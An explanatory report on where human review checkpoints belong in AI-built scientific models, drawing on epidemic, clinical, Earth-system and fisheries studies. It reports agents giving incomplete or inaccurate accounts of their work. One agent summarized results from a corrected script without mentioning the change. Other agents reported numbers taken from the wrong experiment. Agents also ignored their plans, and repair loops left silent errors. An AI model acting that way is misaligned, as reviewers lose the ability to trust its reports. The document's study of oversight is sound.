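# Human Review of AI-Generated Scientific Models: Where Checkpoints Belong and What They Catch

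## How an AI system builds a scientific model

A scientific model is a simplified representation of part of the world, which researchers build to predict what that part will do or to test decisions about it. Philosophers of science call that part the target system (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Models in Science*). In its handbook for models and simulations, NASA (2026) counts the data that go into a model as part of the model, and warns that what a modeler leaves out can matter as much as what they include. Researchers can now ask an AI system in ordinary English for a model and get back equations, code, parameter values and results. A generated model is one that an AI system writes wholly or mostly.

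Three kinds of model show the range. An epidemic model divides a population into groups and sets the rates at which people move between them. The best-known version has four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered, or SEIR for short. Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, write it as four equations:

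dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here N is the total population, β the transmission rate, σ the rate at which exposed people become infectious, and γ the rate at which infectious people recover. The last two rates are each one divided by an average duration, so if people stay infectious for 5 days on average, γ is 1/5 per day.

Engineers use finite-element analysis to calculate quantities such as the stress at the corner of a bracket. The software divides the bracket into many small pieces, called elements, writes equations for how each one deforms under load, and solves them together. The engineer has to supply the bracket's shape, the material's stiffness, the loads, and the places where the bracket is fixed.

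A regression fits an equation that relates an outcome to other measured quantities. To find out whether a job-training program raised wages, an economist might regress wages on participation, age and schooling, and read the number that multiplies participation as the program's effect. This is correct only if the equation accounts for whatever influenced both enrollment and pay, and the economist can't tell from the regression alone whether it does.

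### Agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. To build a simulation, it needs a way to write files, run programs and read their output. *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents* (Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani, 2026) uses the word "agent" for a system built around a language model that operates other software through tools. The agent chooses an operation, reads the result and then chooses the next one, until the task is complete.

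The software around the language model is called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, where the harness is ordinary code that assembles prompts, calls tools and tracks progress. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four requirements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the context window, which is the text the model can take in at once; and controls, such as limits and verification. The controls matter most for human review. A rule that halts the work until a person replies usually sits in the harness, so the same language model can run unattended under one harness and stop for approval at every step under another.

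A run can be so long that few engineers would read all of it. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a harness that drives Abaqus, a commercial finite-element program. On one heat-and-stress problem, the agent that carried out the plan called its language model between 647 and 1,144 times per run.

### From question to release

The pipeline for a generated model has roughly eight stages: question, specification, structure and plan, code, data and parameters, run and calibration, interpretation, and release. NASA's life cycle for models of all kinds follows much the same order. NASA adds that in practice the early phases blend together and the whole series often repeats.

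An experiment by Gozzi and colleagues covers most of the pipeline. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to their epidemic library, Epydemix, and asked it which of four vaccination strategies would keep Italian hospitals under 55,000 occupied beds during an outbreak of a new respiratory virus. In the prompt, they gave some quantities as numbers (a 3-day latent period, a 5-day infectious period, 0.8% of infected people hospitalized) and deliberately left others vague, such as "a high constant per-capita vaccination rate."

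The specification is the written statement of what the model must represent, including its assumptions, inputs and required outputs. Ordinary English can leave these requirements ambiguous. The prompt described a vaccine that "reduces transmission" by about 85%, which could mean that vaccinated people catch the virus less often or that they pass it on less often. The agent's plan took the first meaning, as the researchers intended. Lei and colleagues show how many details an agent may fill in when nobody asks it to stop. Given a one-sentence request for a model of a cube under compression, a language model immediately returned a 193-line script that assumed a steel cube 10 millimeters wide. When the process included a specification stage, the agent instead asked seven groups of questions, on topics including size, material and load.

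The agent next decides which groups, equations or physical effects the model will contain, and in what order to build them. In the Italian study, the agent chose an SEIR model with added groups for vaccinated and hospitalized people. Datta and colleagues' system, EPIAGENT, draws a diagram of the permitted movements between groups (S → E → I → R) and checks it before writing any code, because structural mistakes are harder to find and repair once they are in a program. MarkovSim's plan is a list of steps, each with an objective, an approach and a way to check the result.

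Systems differ most at the code stage. EPIAGENT writes a new simulator for each scenario, while the agent in the Italian study filled in a configuration file of about 20 lines and relied on tested library code for the simulation. Using library code removes many opportunities for programming errors, though the agent still supplies the values in the file.

Those values belong to the data and parameters stage. The Italian model used a real population of 59.4 million and tables of who meets whom at home, school, work and in the community. The model then runs, and where observations exist, the modeler can also calibrate it, which NASA defines as adjusting parameters to improve agreement with a reference. Datta and colleagues calibrate against recorded infections and deaths, using an optimizer to adjust the parameters until the squared difference between the simulated and recorded curves is small.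 The Italian study had no records to calibrate against because its virus was imaginary.

The agent then interprets the model's output to produce an answer. In the run that Gozzi and colleagues print in full, hospital occupancy without vaccination peaked at roughly 95,000 beds and 80.4% of the population caught the virus. Rapid vaccination cut that share to 5.6%, and the agent advised, "invest in rollout speed first." This advice depended partly on vaccination rates that the agent had picked. In four repeats of the study, it picked different rates each time, though always in the right order. A repeat took just under ten minutes on average and cost $2.98.

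Release is when developers hand over a model. In NASA's scheme, release fixes a baseline version with its documentation, and anyone who wants to change that version later must justify the change and get it authorized.

AI systems can build good models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) presents a system called ERA, whose model of US COVID-19 hospitalizations had an average error score of 26 for the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the combined forecast of the teams that report to the national forecasting hub (lower is better). ERA's forecasts were retrospective, and such tests can make a model look more accurate than it is if they use corrections that officials made after the forecast date, the problem named in the title of *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026). Working modelers are also starting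 to use these tools. At a hackathon in November 2026, described on the event page for AMMnet's *Working with an AI Coding Agent* (2026), participants had OpenAI's Codex forecast a real measles outbreak from its first eight observations, then reviewed the code and questioned the assumptions.

### Verification and validation

Modelers distinguish verification, which checks whether the code implements the specification, from validation, which checks whether the model represents the real system well enough for its intended use. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, phrases verification as "Was this implemented correctly?" and validation as whether the model accurately represents the real world. A model of a bracket can pass verification and fail validation if the code applies the specified load but the real bracket carries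 twice as much.

Developers of AI systems use "verification" and "validation" more loosely, which can mislead a reader. Epydemix has a "validate" command that checks a configuration file for inconsistent settings and out-of-range values, but doesn't compare the model with a real epidemic. MarkovSim checks at each step that the code runs and that the result has the physics the plan called for, such as a load pointing in the right direction. Both checks are verification because they compare the result with the plan. EPIAGENT's validation module checks whether outcomes are plausible and whether they differ between scenarios as the descriptions imply. This is useful, but it is closer to checking a model against its brief than against the real world.

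### A worked example: one wrong number

A simplified version of the Italian study shows what such checks can miss. A health department asks an agent how many people a new virus would infect if nobody intervened. The specification gives a latent period of 3 days, an infectious period of 5 days and a basic reproduction number (R0) of 2.5, meaning that one infected person infects an average of 2.5 others when everyone else is susceptible. The population is closed (nobody enters or leaves) and evenly mixed (everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else), and people who recover stay immune. Real populations don't meet these assumptions, but *Epidemic interventions* defends an even simpler model, with no latent period, as a benchmark for more complex ones.

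Under these assumptions, R0 is the transmission rate times the infectious period, so the agent needs a rate of 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 per day. The agent in the Italian study did the same calculation, then divided 0.5 by 13.9, a number that summarizes Italy's contact tables, to get 0.036.

The share of people ever infected, z, follows from a short argument that *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* sets out. If a share z of the population catches the virus and each case passes it on R0 times, then the average person receives R0 × z transmissions over the whole epidemic. When these land at random, the chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 z). People who receive none are the people who escape infection, so

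z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

Algebraic rearrangement can't give z in elementary terms, but iteration can approximate it. Setting z = 1 on the right-hand side gives a new value on the left, which then replaces z on the right, and so on. With R0 = 2.5 the successive values are 0.918, 0.899, 0.894 and 0.893, and they settle at about 0.89.

Suppose the agent correctly calculates the transmission rate while planning and writes it into the code as a fixed number, 0.5. A few lines later, it uses the latent period, 3 days, as the infectious period too. R0 in the running model is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The same procedure now gives 0.777, 0.688 and 0.644, converging more slowly than before to about 0.58.

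| | As specified | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Latent period | 3 days | 3 days |
| Infectious period | 5 days | 3 days |
| Transmission rate | 0.5 per day | 0.5 per day |
| R0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Share ever infected | about 89% | about 58% |
| People infected in a city of one million | about 893,000 | about 583,000 |
| Share to immunize in advance, 1 − 1/R0 | 60% | 33% |

The last row uses the herd immunity threshold from *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models*. This threshold is the share of people who must be immune beforehand to keep an outbreak from growing. A department that trusted the faulty model would plan for about half the vaccination it needs.

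The errors in R0 and the final share come from combining a wrong duration with an unchanged rate. If the agent had recomputed the rate from the wrong duration (2.5 / 3, or about 0.83 per day), R0 would have stayed at 2.5 and the final share at 89%, and only the timing would have been wrong. The latent period doesn't affect the final share, because it delays infections without changing how many each person causes.

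The faulty run looks normal. The code finishes without a warning, and infections rise, peak and fall, although early on they double about every nine days instead of every five. EPIAGENT's verification module tests, among other things, that no group goes negative and that the four groups always add up to the total population, and both are true here. The structure is still S → E → I → R. Three days is a believable infectious period for a respiratory virus, so a check on permitted ranges would probably accept it. Validation would help little, because a new virus has no past epidemics to compare with. If early case counts did exist, calibration might hide the mistake by raising the transmission rate to make up for the short infectious period. An error that lets the code run and give plausible output is a silent error. Real generated models contain them too, such as a reversed sign in one of MarkovSim's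 stress results.

A person who compared the recovery rate in the code with the specification would see 1/3 where it should be 1/5. The difficulty is getting someone to make that comparison. The department has to decide whether a reviewer's attention would be most useful on the specification, the plan, the code, the parameter values or the final curve. It also needs to know whether review catches errors, since a reviewer who receives a smooth curve and a figure of 58% may simply approve them. And it has to choose whether a scientist should correct the model while the agent is building it or leave the agent alone until the result is finished.

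## Errors that automatic checks miss

A silent error, like the wrong infectious period in the epidemic example, produces no error message. Finding it requires comparing the work with a standard, such as the specification, a known answer or past records. Each automatic check makes one such comparison and misses any error that doesn't change the result. The comparison that could expose an error depends largely on the stage at which the error enters the pipeline. The table gives an invented example for each stage, all from a finite-element model of a bracket.

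| Where the error enters | Example | Automatic check that could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The request says steel, but the real bracket is aluminum | Comparison with measurements of the real bracket |
| Structure | The model leaves out heat, so temperature has no effect on stress | A test that changes the temperature and looks for a change in stress |
| Code | A formula uses the bracket's width where it needs the thickness | A simple case with a known answer |
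| Conflict between steps | One step writes lengths in millimeters and the next reads them as meters | A comparison of the units and values that the two steps use |
| Reading of results | The report gives the stress at one corner as the stress at another | A trace from each reported number to its source |

### Gaps in the specification

A check that compares code with a specification can't find a fault in the specification. If both omit a necessary step, the check won't detect the omission.

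In a 2026 paper in *Fish and Fisheries*, summarized in Seascapemodels' *AI agents can create convincing ecological models*, Brown and colleagues tested what agents do about such a gap. They gave Roo Code, an open-source coding agent, specification sheets several pages long for three tasks: a regression of fish abundance on coral habitat, a growth curve, and an estimate of how much catch each young fish eventually yields. They ran each task ten times with each of four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, and the open-weight Kimi K2 under two hosting arrangements) and scored the accuracy, code and report against a rubric.

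The researchers deliberately left a routine step, the check for collinearity, out of the regression sheet. Predictors are collinear when they rise and fall together, so that a regression can't separate their effects. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. At R² = 0.9 the factor is 10, and the standard error of that predictor's estimated effect is about three times (√10) as large as it would be with unrelated predictors. The predictors in the fish data were strongly collinear, and none of the agents checked. The regressions ran normally and the results looked coherent. Testing how well the equation fits wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because collinearity doesn't worsen the fit.

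Those models date from 2025, but a newer one left the same kind of gap in clinical statistics. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 public data on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Across 27 separate runs, the agent only proposed research questions in nine, wrote its own analysis plan for outcomes it was given in another nine, and received a finished plan in the last nine. The main method was Cox regression, which estimates how a characteristic, such as vision at the start of treatment, changes the rate at which patients reach some event. It assumes that the ratio between two patients' rates stays constant over time. The agent did not test that assumption or check for collinearity in any run. When the researchers later asked for these checks explicitly,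 the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs.

The researchers then applied the checks to the published analysis that served as their answer key. Several of its variables violated the constant-ratio assumption, and its code treated records from the same patient as independent. An agent that matched the answer key's figures exactly would have reproduced both faults.

Vague wording also caused errors. For one outcome, the published analysis included 5,978 eyes. All six runs that wrote their own plans in Claude's Chat and Code interfaces included only 5,794, because their code used a strict inequality at the eligibility cutoff (for example, "more than" instead of "at least"). A 3% loss is too small to look odd in a results table. When the researchers supplied a plan with explicit eligibility rules, seven of the eight completed runs had the right number.

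### Structures that fit only the past

A model's structure determines which inputs can affect which outputs. A generated program may lack the connection between an input and an output and still reproduce every past record if that input never varied in them.

Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, found a clear case among simulators that language models had written from documents about loan applications. Every applicant in the records spent exactly one day completing a form. A correct simulator would calculate

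finish time = start time + time on form + time for later steps

One program read how long each applicant's form took from the records, but ignored that value and always added one day. Every recorded form took exactly one day, so the program still reproduced all outcomes in all four recorded runs. It also got a perfect score on the history check used by the platform that generated it, which hides some recorded outcomes, runs the program on the recorded inputs and compares the results. The researchers then asked when an applicant would have finished if the form had taken one second. The program still added a day, so its answer was 86,399 seconds too late, and the delay spread to other applicants who were waiting for the same staff. More records of the same kind wouldn't have exposed the fault, because the form would have taken one day in those too.

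The researchers' library, Vouch, adds tests for the specific change that a question asks about. For a question about form times, it adds, for example, an hour to another applicant's form time and runs the program again. That applicant's results must change, and nothing that happened before the form may change. The loan program fails because its output stays the same. Software engineers call this a metamorphic test. It checks how two runs must relate to each other, so nobody needs to know the correct answer to either.

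Most of the wrong answers in the study came from questions about routing, where a process sends some cases one way and the rest another. The documents list the random number that decided each case's route. A case with the number 0.5 takes the first route if that route has a 60% probability and the second if it has 30%, so it is possible to work out exactly which cases must switch when the probabilities change. One question changed a decision point in the loan process to a 30/70 split and asked when a certain application would end. All six programs that Claude models had built on one platform, OTF-Tools, passed the history check and answered 47,253 seconds, the recorded time. The right answer was 207,014 seconds, or about 57 hours instead of 13. Vouch caught the fault by looking at a different application, which should have switched routes given its random number but hadn't in the programs'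 output.

The main comparison covers 62 programs by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and 7,056 pairings of a program with a question.

| Check | Share of pairings with a trusted answer | Wrong answers trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's own acceptance check | 90.0% | 277 |
| History check on the run in question | 85.1% | 207 |
| History check plus generic tests | 84.9% | 205 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

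Errors fell because the tests were matched to the questions. A check can always reduce errors by refusing more questions, but refusing at random until coverage fell to 80.1% would have left about 246 wrong answers. The generic tests, which varied randomly chosen kinds of input, removed only two more errors than the history check.

The evidence for this result is narrow. OTF-Tools programs produced 202 of the 207 errors that the history check missed, while 16 programs from a general coding agent produced no wrong answers. Vouch also rejected 430 of 6,075 correct answers. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues wrote the tests themselves, one for each kind of change, and leave open whether the gain holds for faults that the tests don't target. Their workflow data also include every random number, which a real business could not supply.

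### Code that runs after repair

Some code is wrong even though the specification is clear. In the fisheries experiment, both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the first age class when estimating catch, although the sheet told them not to. The calculation starts with a number of young fish and reduces it year by year. In its simplest form, an extra year of natural mortality at the start multiplies every later age group, and therefore the catch, by exp(−M), where M is the natural mortality rate. With an illustrative M of 0.2 per year, the estimated catch falls by 18% at every level of fishing. The curve keeps its shape, so it doesn't look wrong. A successful run would not reveal the mistake, but a test that the first age class contains exactly the starting number of fish would.

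Agents usually test their code by running it and fixing whatever crashes. Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, measured how that practice affects silent errors, which don't cause a crash. Their seven tasks involved analyzing rivers and land surfaces in output from E3SM, the US Department of Energy's Earth system model. Six language models attempted each task four times by writing a Python script from scratch, and four times by choosing and connecting tools from a library of 24 that experts had validated. In the second method, the models could use only those tools, and a separate engine ran the result.

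The researchers compared every run with a reference they had built and inspected by hand. A run succeeded only if its final numbers matched the reference exactly. It was a silent failure if it finished and looked plausible but had different numbers, and an obvious failure if any specialist would reject the output on sight. After a crash, the language model received the error message and could try again up to three times.

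| Outcome (168 runs in each column) | Free code, first attempt | Free code, after repair | Validated tools, first attempt | Validated tools, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obvious failure | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

Repair got 61 of the crashed scripts to finish, but only 6 were correct and 39 became silent failures. The silent-failure rate for free code rose from 16% to 39%. Among free-code runs that looked correct, the share that were correct fell from 25% (9 of 36) to 19% (15 of 81).

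Suppose a script has a wrong file path and also averages map cells without weighting them by area. The wrong path stops the script, and the language model uses the error message to fix it. The script then finishes and the repair loop ends, but the weights are still missing. The analyst now has a map that they might publish without noticing the error. A repair can also introduce a new mistake of method, because the loop accepts any change that makes the script run. During repair, the number of failures that Zhou and colleagues traced to the choice or combination of algorithms grew from 5 to 34.

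The stronger models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) still accounted for 26 of the 39 crashes that turned into silent failures. With the validated tools, the same three models succeeded in all 84 runs after repair. The tools handle units, weighting and time averages internally, so a crash usually comes from a bad connection or setting, which an error message can help fix.

The strict scoring favors the tools, because a sound script that rounds differently would fail. One silent failure, a GPT-5 script that did not account for the ocean in coastal cells, gave river-basin averages within 1–2% of the reference, which might be close enough for some purposes. But rounding can't explain most of the gap, because 24 of the 27 initial silent failures in free code came from mistakes in units, weighting or algorithms. The researchers also acknowledge that different prompts would have given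 different failure rates.

Seascapemodels recommends running an agent several times and comparing the outputs. This exposes mistakes that vary from run to run, as many did in the fisheries tasks, but not mistakes that the runs share. In one E3SM task, five of the six language models averaged daily river flow into monthly values before looking for extremes, which flattens them. The outputs of the six clinical runs that dropped 184 eyes from the data matched exactly.

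### Steps that contradict each other

Code can run without errors and still not follow a correct plan. The finished plan in the clinical study excluded the number of eye injections from the Cox model and explained why. Every run that arranged the data into follow-up intervals, as the plan described, included the injection count in the formula anyway. Four of the eight completed runs reported a hazard ratio for starting vision between 1.22 and 1.26, which looks as believable as the 1.43 in the published analysis. A ratio of 1.43 means that eyes reached good vision at a 43% higher rate for every five extra letters they could read on the chart at the start.

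Detecting this automatically would require comparing the variables in the formula with those in the plan. That is easy if the plan lists them in a form software can read, and harder if the exclusion is a sentence in a paragraph. Reviewing the plan alone gives little protection. Wu and colleagues judged two of the agent's own plans the best, but one led to a script that crashed and the other to a formula containing the injection count that the plan had ruled out. The least specific plan led to the correct number of eyes. With nine plans this may be chance, but it is reason enough to check the code separately.

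Records can also conflict. After the crash, the agent ran a corrected script and summarized the results without mentioning the change, so a reader who opened the original script would have seen code that did not produce those results.

In another run, the agent worked in Python instead of R and split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals. The clue was the row count in the log, which was 83,088 compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. The model's concordance, the share of comparable pairs that it ranks in the right order, was 0.867 instead of 0.749, so a check that required a minimum concordance would have passed this run more easily than a correct one.

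### Numbers from the wrong source

Errors can also enter after the model has finished, when the agent writes up what it found. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied this in papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 published papers in the computational and physical sciences. The organizers released all the agents' working files, so the researchers could look for the source of each number.

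Of 256 numbers labeled by hand from 18 papers, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes rather than results, 158 traced to the right result, and 53 had no proper support. Only 6 of those 53 were absent from the files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another credited the new method with a score that belonged to the baseline. A third reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was a time in seconds.

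The obvious automatic check is to search the files for each reported number. In this sample, it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, most of which really were in the files. Wrong numbers can also match by coincidence, because an agent's files can hold thousands of values. If 2,000 values are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the chance that an invented three-decimal number matches at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. When the researchers changed the last digits of real claims to make them wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

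Their own checker asks whether the words around a number match the label on the stored result. If C is the set of content words around the claim and E the set of words in the label and file path, the score is

|C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

so shared words raise it, and long, generic labels lower it. A sentence with eight content words that shares two of them with a three-word label scores 2/√(9 × 8), or 0.24, which is above the threshold of 0.12. The checker also repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values, and certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than all of them. In one paper an entropy of 0.8749 matched a stored value named for that entropy and passed. An encoder result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, the best of which was a configuration setting, and did not pass.

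Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only 23% of the claims, after weighting for how the researchers drew their sample. More than half of the claims it didn't certify were also traceable, so a missing certificate is a reason to look at a number but not evidence that it is wrong. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers from one agent, OpenAI's astra-6, compared with 8–17% for seven of the others.

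A number can also match its source and still mislead. The clinical run with too many intervals produced a hazard ratio in the wrong direction for how long patients kept good vision. The agent copied the result correctly from its log and wrote that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision. Checking that sentence against the log would not have caught the error, but an eye doctor would probably have questioned it.

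### What remains for a person

Most unit errors, weighting errors and misplaced numbers should be gone or flagged if a team uses validated tools, tests with known answers, tests aimed at each requested change, standard statistical diagnostics and a trace for every reported number. The mistakes most likely to remain are in whatever the checks rely on being correct.

The first errors that automatic checks can miss are in the specification. Zhou and colleagues say that their tools don't remove errors of scientific judgment, and that users must know which variables, measures and datasets suit their question. Some language models will also assemble an analysis from the available tools even when none of the tools fits the request. Settings that pass the checks can also be wrong. All eight silent failures with the validated tools came from one small model, o4-mini, which consistently entered "1985–1989"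 as the two years 1985 and 1989 on the 13-step water-balance task. Both years are valid in the dataset, so the engine accepted them. Someone who understood the question could have spotted the two-item list in a short settings file.

People also have to choose and maintain the checks. The agents calculated a variance inflation factor only when somebody asked, although a computer can do it instantly. Vouch's tests worked because its developers had thought about what each kind of change should do. Validated tools can also go out of date. If E3SM's developers rename a variable or alter an output convention, the tools may keep running but give wrong results.

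Automatic checks can also leave cases unresolved. When Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a staff pool, 47.1% of the programs' answers were wrong, and every program failed the history check on the new records. Vouch therefore approved no answers, not even the correct ones. This was safe, but it left every question for someone else to answer, just when a manager planning a staffing change would want a simulator.

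The reviewer's last job is to interpret the results, which includes noticing when an effect runs in an implausible direction or a conclusion goes beyond the data. In the clinical study, a clinician rated 8 of the 17 narrative summaries as satisfactory on every criterion, 7 as having a minor issue and 2 as seriously deficient. One of those two described a drug as superior on an outcome for which the published analysis had found no difference.

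All of this work requires expertise, and some of it is slow. Wu and colleagues found that checking the code line by line used up much of the time the agent had saved. In R-bloggers' *Do AI coding agents save scientists time?* (2026), an ecologist writes that they won't use an agent's code without understanding the logic of every line, and that they often find it faster to write the analysis with an autocomplete tool.

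## What counts as a review checkpoint

A review checkpoint is a point in the pipeline where a person examines an agent's work and gives an answer that can change what happens next. If the reviewer would give the same answer regardless of the work, the review is only a formality. Careful review takes expert time, so a team has to decide in advance where to place checkpoints and what the reviewer can do at each one.

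Whether both are true depends on six details. The table lists them for the epidemic model in the worked example, where the agent used an infectious period of 3 days instead of the specified 5.

| Part | Example: a checkpoint on the epidemic model's parameters |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent has filled in every parameter and is ready to run the model |
| What the reviewer sees | Each value in the code, next to the value in the specification |
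| Reviewer | An epidemiologist at the health department |
| Criterion | Every pair matches, or the reviewer accepts the reason for the difference |
| Power | The model can't run without approval, and the reviewer can correct values |
| Record | The table, the decision, the reviewer's name and the version of the code |

This reviewer would see the mismatch and could fix it before the run. If they saw only the finished epidemic curve, the error would probably get through, even if the other five details stayed the same.

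Practical advice may cover only some of the six. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page for researchers at Harvard, recommends review points between stages, where the researcher checks intermediate output, adds knowledge of the field or changes course. It also recommends recording prompts, code, data versions, random seeds and tool outputs. It warns researchers to check that code does what the text claims, but otherwise leaves them to decide what counts as a pass.

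### Types of checkpoint

A gate stops the pipeline until someone approves. If the reviewer does nothing, nothing happens.

It can be hard to tell from a system's description whether it has a gate. *TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the drug company Roche that drafts reports on whether acting on a gene or protein is likely to harm patients. Some agents write sections on topics such as genetics, and others combine the findings. Experts can edit a section, add text, upload sources or rerun the agent responsible, and they keep the final say. Zheng and colleagues argue that reviewing by section lets an expert catch a mistake before it spreads to the combined findings. But they write that this review begins after the system has generated an initial report, and by then the mistake could already have spread. The review is a gate only if the agents that combine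 the findings wait for it.

An agent can also stop and ask, as MarkovSim did before it modeled the cube. Similarly, *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) lets a person step in when automated repair fails. Its system turns written procedures, such as a company's rules for buying hardware, into tests of whether an agent follows them. A language model writes the tests and, separately, a formal model of the same rules. A logic solver then looks for a sequence of actions that one accepts and the other rejects. The language model has up to five rounds to repair such conflicts. If it fails, a person can see the scenario, the tests, the conflicting sequence and the relevant part of the manual, and make the repair. Another small gate prevents the software from overwriting that repair without human approval.

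This is a well-specified checkpoint, but Anand and colleagues didn't use it. The system generated 703 test cases, and 285 reached the final benchmark. The researchers left the unresolved conflicts unreviewed and instead inspected the cases that had passed automatically, removing a few.

That inspection was worthwhile because a request for help depends on a problem being detected. If the language model misread a rule the same way in both the tests and the formal model, the two would match and no request would follow. Anand and colleagues found no case of this, but it could easily happen elsewhere. In the clinical runs that dropped eyes from the data, nothing prompted the agent to ask for help.

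Another option is to review a sample. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *AgentSim*, choose steps on which language models disagree. Their platform records how models search documents and answer questions, but the trigger would work for any choice that several models can make independently. One model proposes an action, two others evaluate it and may revise it, and the software calculates a divergence score:

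divergence = 1 − (number of models choosing the commonest action / number of models)

A person reviews the step if the score is above 0.4. With three models, the score is 1 − 3/3 = 0 if all agree, 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 if one dissents, and 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 if all three differ, so a step goes to a person only when all three differ. If two of the models reading the epidemic specification wrongly set the infectious period to 3 days and the third disagrees, the score is 0.33 and nobody reviews the step. A threshold of 0.3 would catch this, but it would also send the reviewer all the other steps on which a single model dissented.

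The reviewer in AgentSim sees the competing outputs and can promote the best one, revise it or discard the whole trajectory. A rubric covers whether the documents fit the query, whether there is enough evidence and whether the answer reflects that evidence. A second person reviews 10% of the flagged steps to check the first reviewer's work.

How often such a trigger can fire depends partly on the lead model, because disagreement is only possible when the system consults another model. With DeepSeek-V3 as the lead model, the system consulted the others for alternatives in only 0.1% of steps, compared with about 65% for GPT-4o. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 79.3% of starting queries had better-supported answers after validation, but validation also included automatic searches for more evidence. They don't say how many steps people reviewed, so we can't tell from this result how much human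 review contributed.

Random sampling doesn't depend on models disagreeing, so it can catch errors that every model shares. It suits work with many similar items. If 5% of several thousand extracted data values are wrong, a random sample of 60 will include at least one wrong value about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Random sampling is a poor way to find a single mistake, because someone who reads a random tenth of a program's lines has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the line with the wrong infectious period.

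A person can also watch the run and interrupt it. Unlike at a gate, the work continues if the watcher does nothing. Live monitoring is hard to do well on a run as long as MarkovSim's, and the watcher intervenes only if they happen to notice something. Alarms can help. An alert for any step that changes the number of patients would have drawn attention to the missing eyes.

An audit, which examines the work after the run, is a checkpoint only if the result can still change. The inspection by Anand and colleagues qualifies because they removed faulty tests before releasing the benchmark. An audit that finds an error in the infectious period after the health department has bought its vaccine is too late to affect that purchase, though it may prevent the next mistake.

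### Levels of automation

Engineers classified ways of dividing work between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank's widely used scale has ten levels, from a person doing everything (1) to a computer that decides and acts without regard to the person (10). The types of checkpoint correspond loosely to levels on this scale.

| Type | If the reviewer does nothing | Nearest level |
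|---|---|---|
| Gate | The work stops | 5: the computer acts if a person approves |
| Live monitoring | The work continues | 6: a person has limited time to veto |
| Audit after the run | The result stands | 7 or 8: the computer acts, then informs a person, either always or on request |
| Agent's question | The agent waits or picks an answer | 9: the computer informs a person only if it decides to |
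| Sample | Sampled items wait and the rest continue | 5 for the sample, 10 for the rest |

The agent's question ranks surprisingly high. It looks like deference, but the computer controls whether the person learns that there was anything to decide.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. Suppose the health department's agent collects the parameters, runs the model and recommends a vaccination target, and an official must approve the target before anyone orders vaccine. The choice of action is at level 5, but gathering and analysis are close to level 10. The department can truthfully say that a human approves every decision, even though the 58%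 figure the official receives already contains the error.

Critics object that putting automation and human control on a single scale assumes that more of one means less of the other. A harness can provide a high degree of both by running every simulation automatically while letting a scientist change any assumption and rerun the simulations.

### Hard cases

Suppose an agent shows a scientist a 193-line script and the scientist clicks "approve" two seconds later. The software records a passed checkpoint, but the scientist would have approved the script whatever it contained. A team can test for this by occasionally planting an error and checking whether the reviewer still approves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, makes such approvals more likely. The Kempner Institute advises researchers to review more carefully as agents become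 more capable, though people probably tend to do the opposite.

A reviewer who receives only a summary may have enough information to doubt a conclusion, such as the "paradoxical" one in the clinical study, but not to find the cause in the code. A team that relies on summaries therefore has a checkpoint on the interpretation but none on the code, and it should state this in its records.

Some reviewers have the authority to refuse but don't know enough to use it. A project manager who has to approve a Cox regression may have to rely mostly on the agent's own explanation. A narrower criterion can help. For example, the manager could check that the formula uses the variables in the plan, and a statistician could judge the plan itself. A junior analyst can also see a problem but have no power to hold up the release, so the pipeline continues whatever the analyst concludes.

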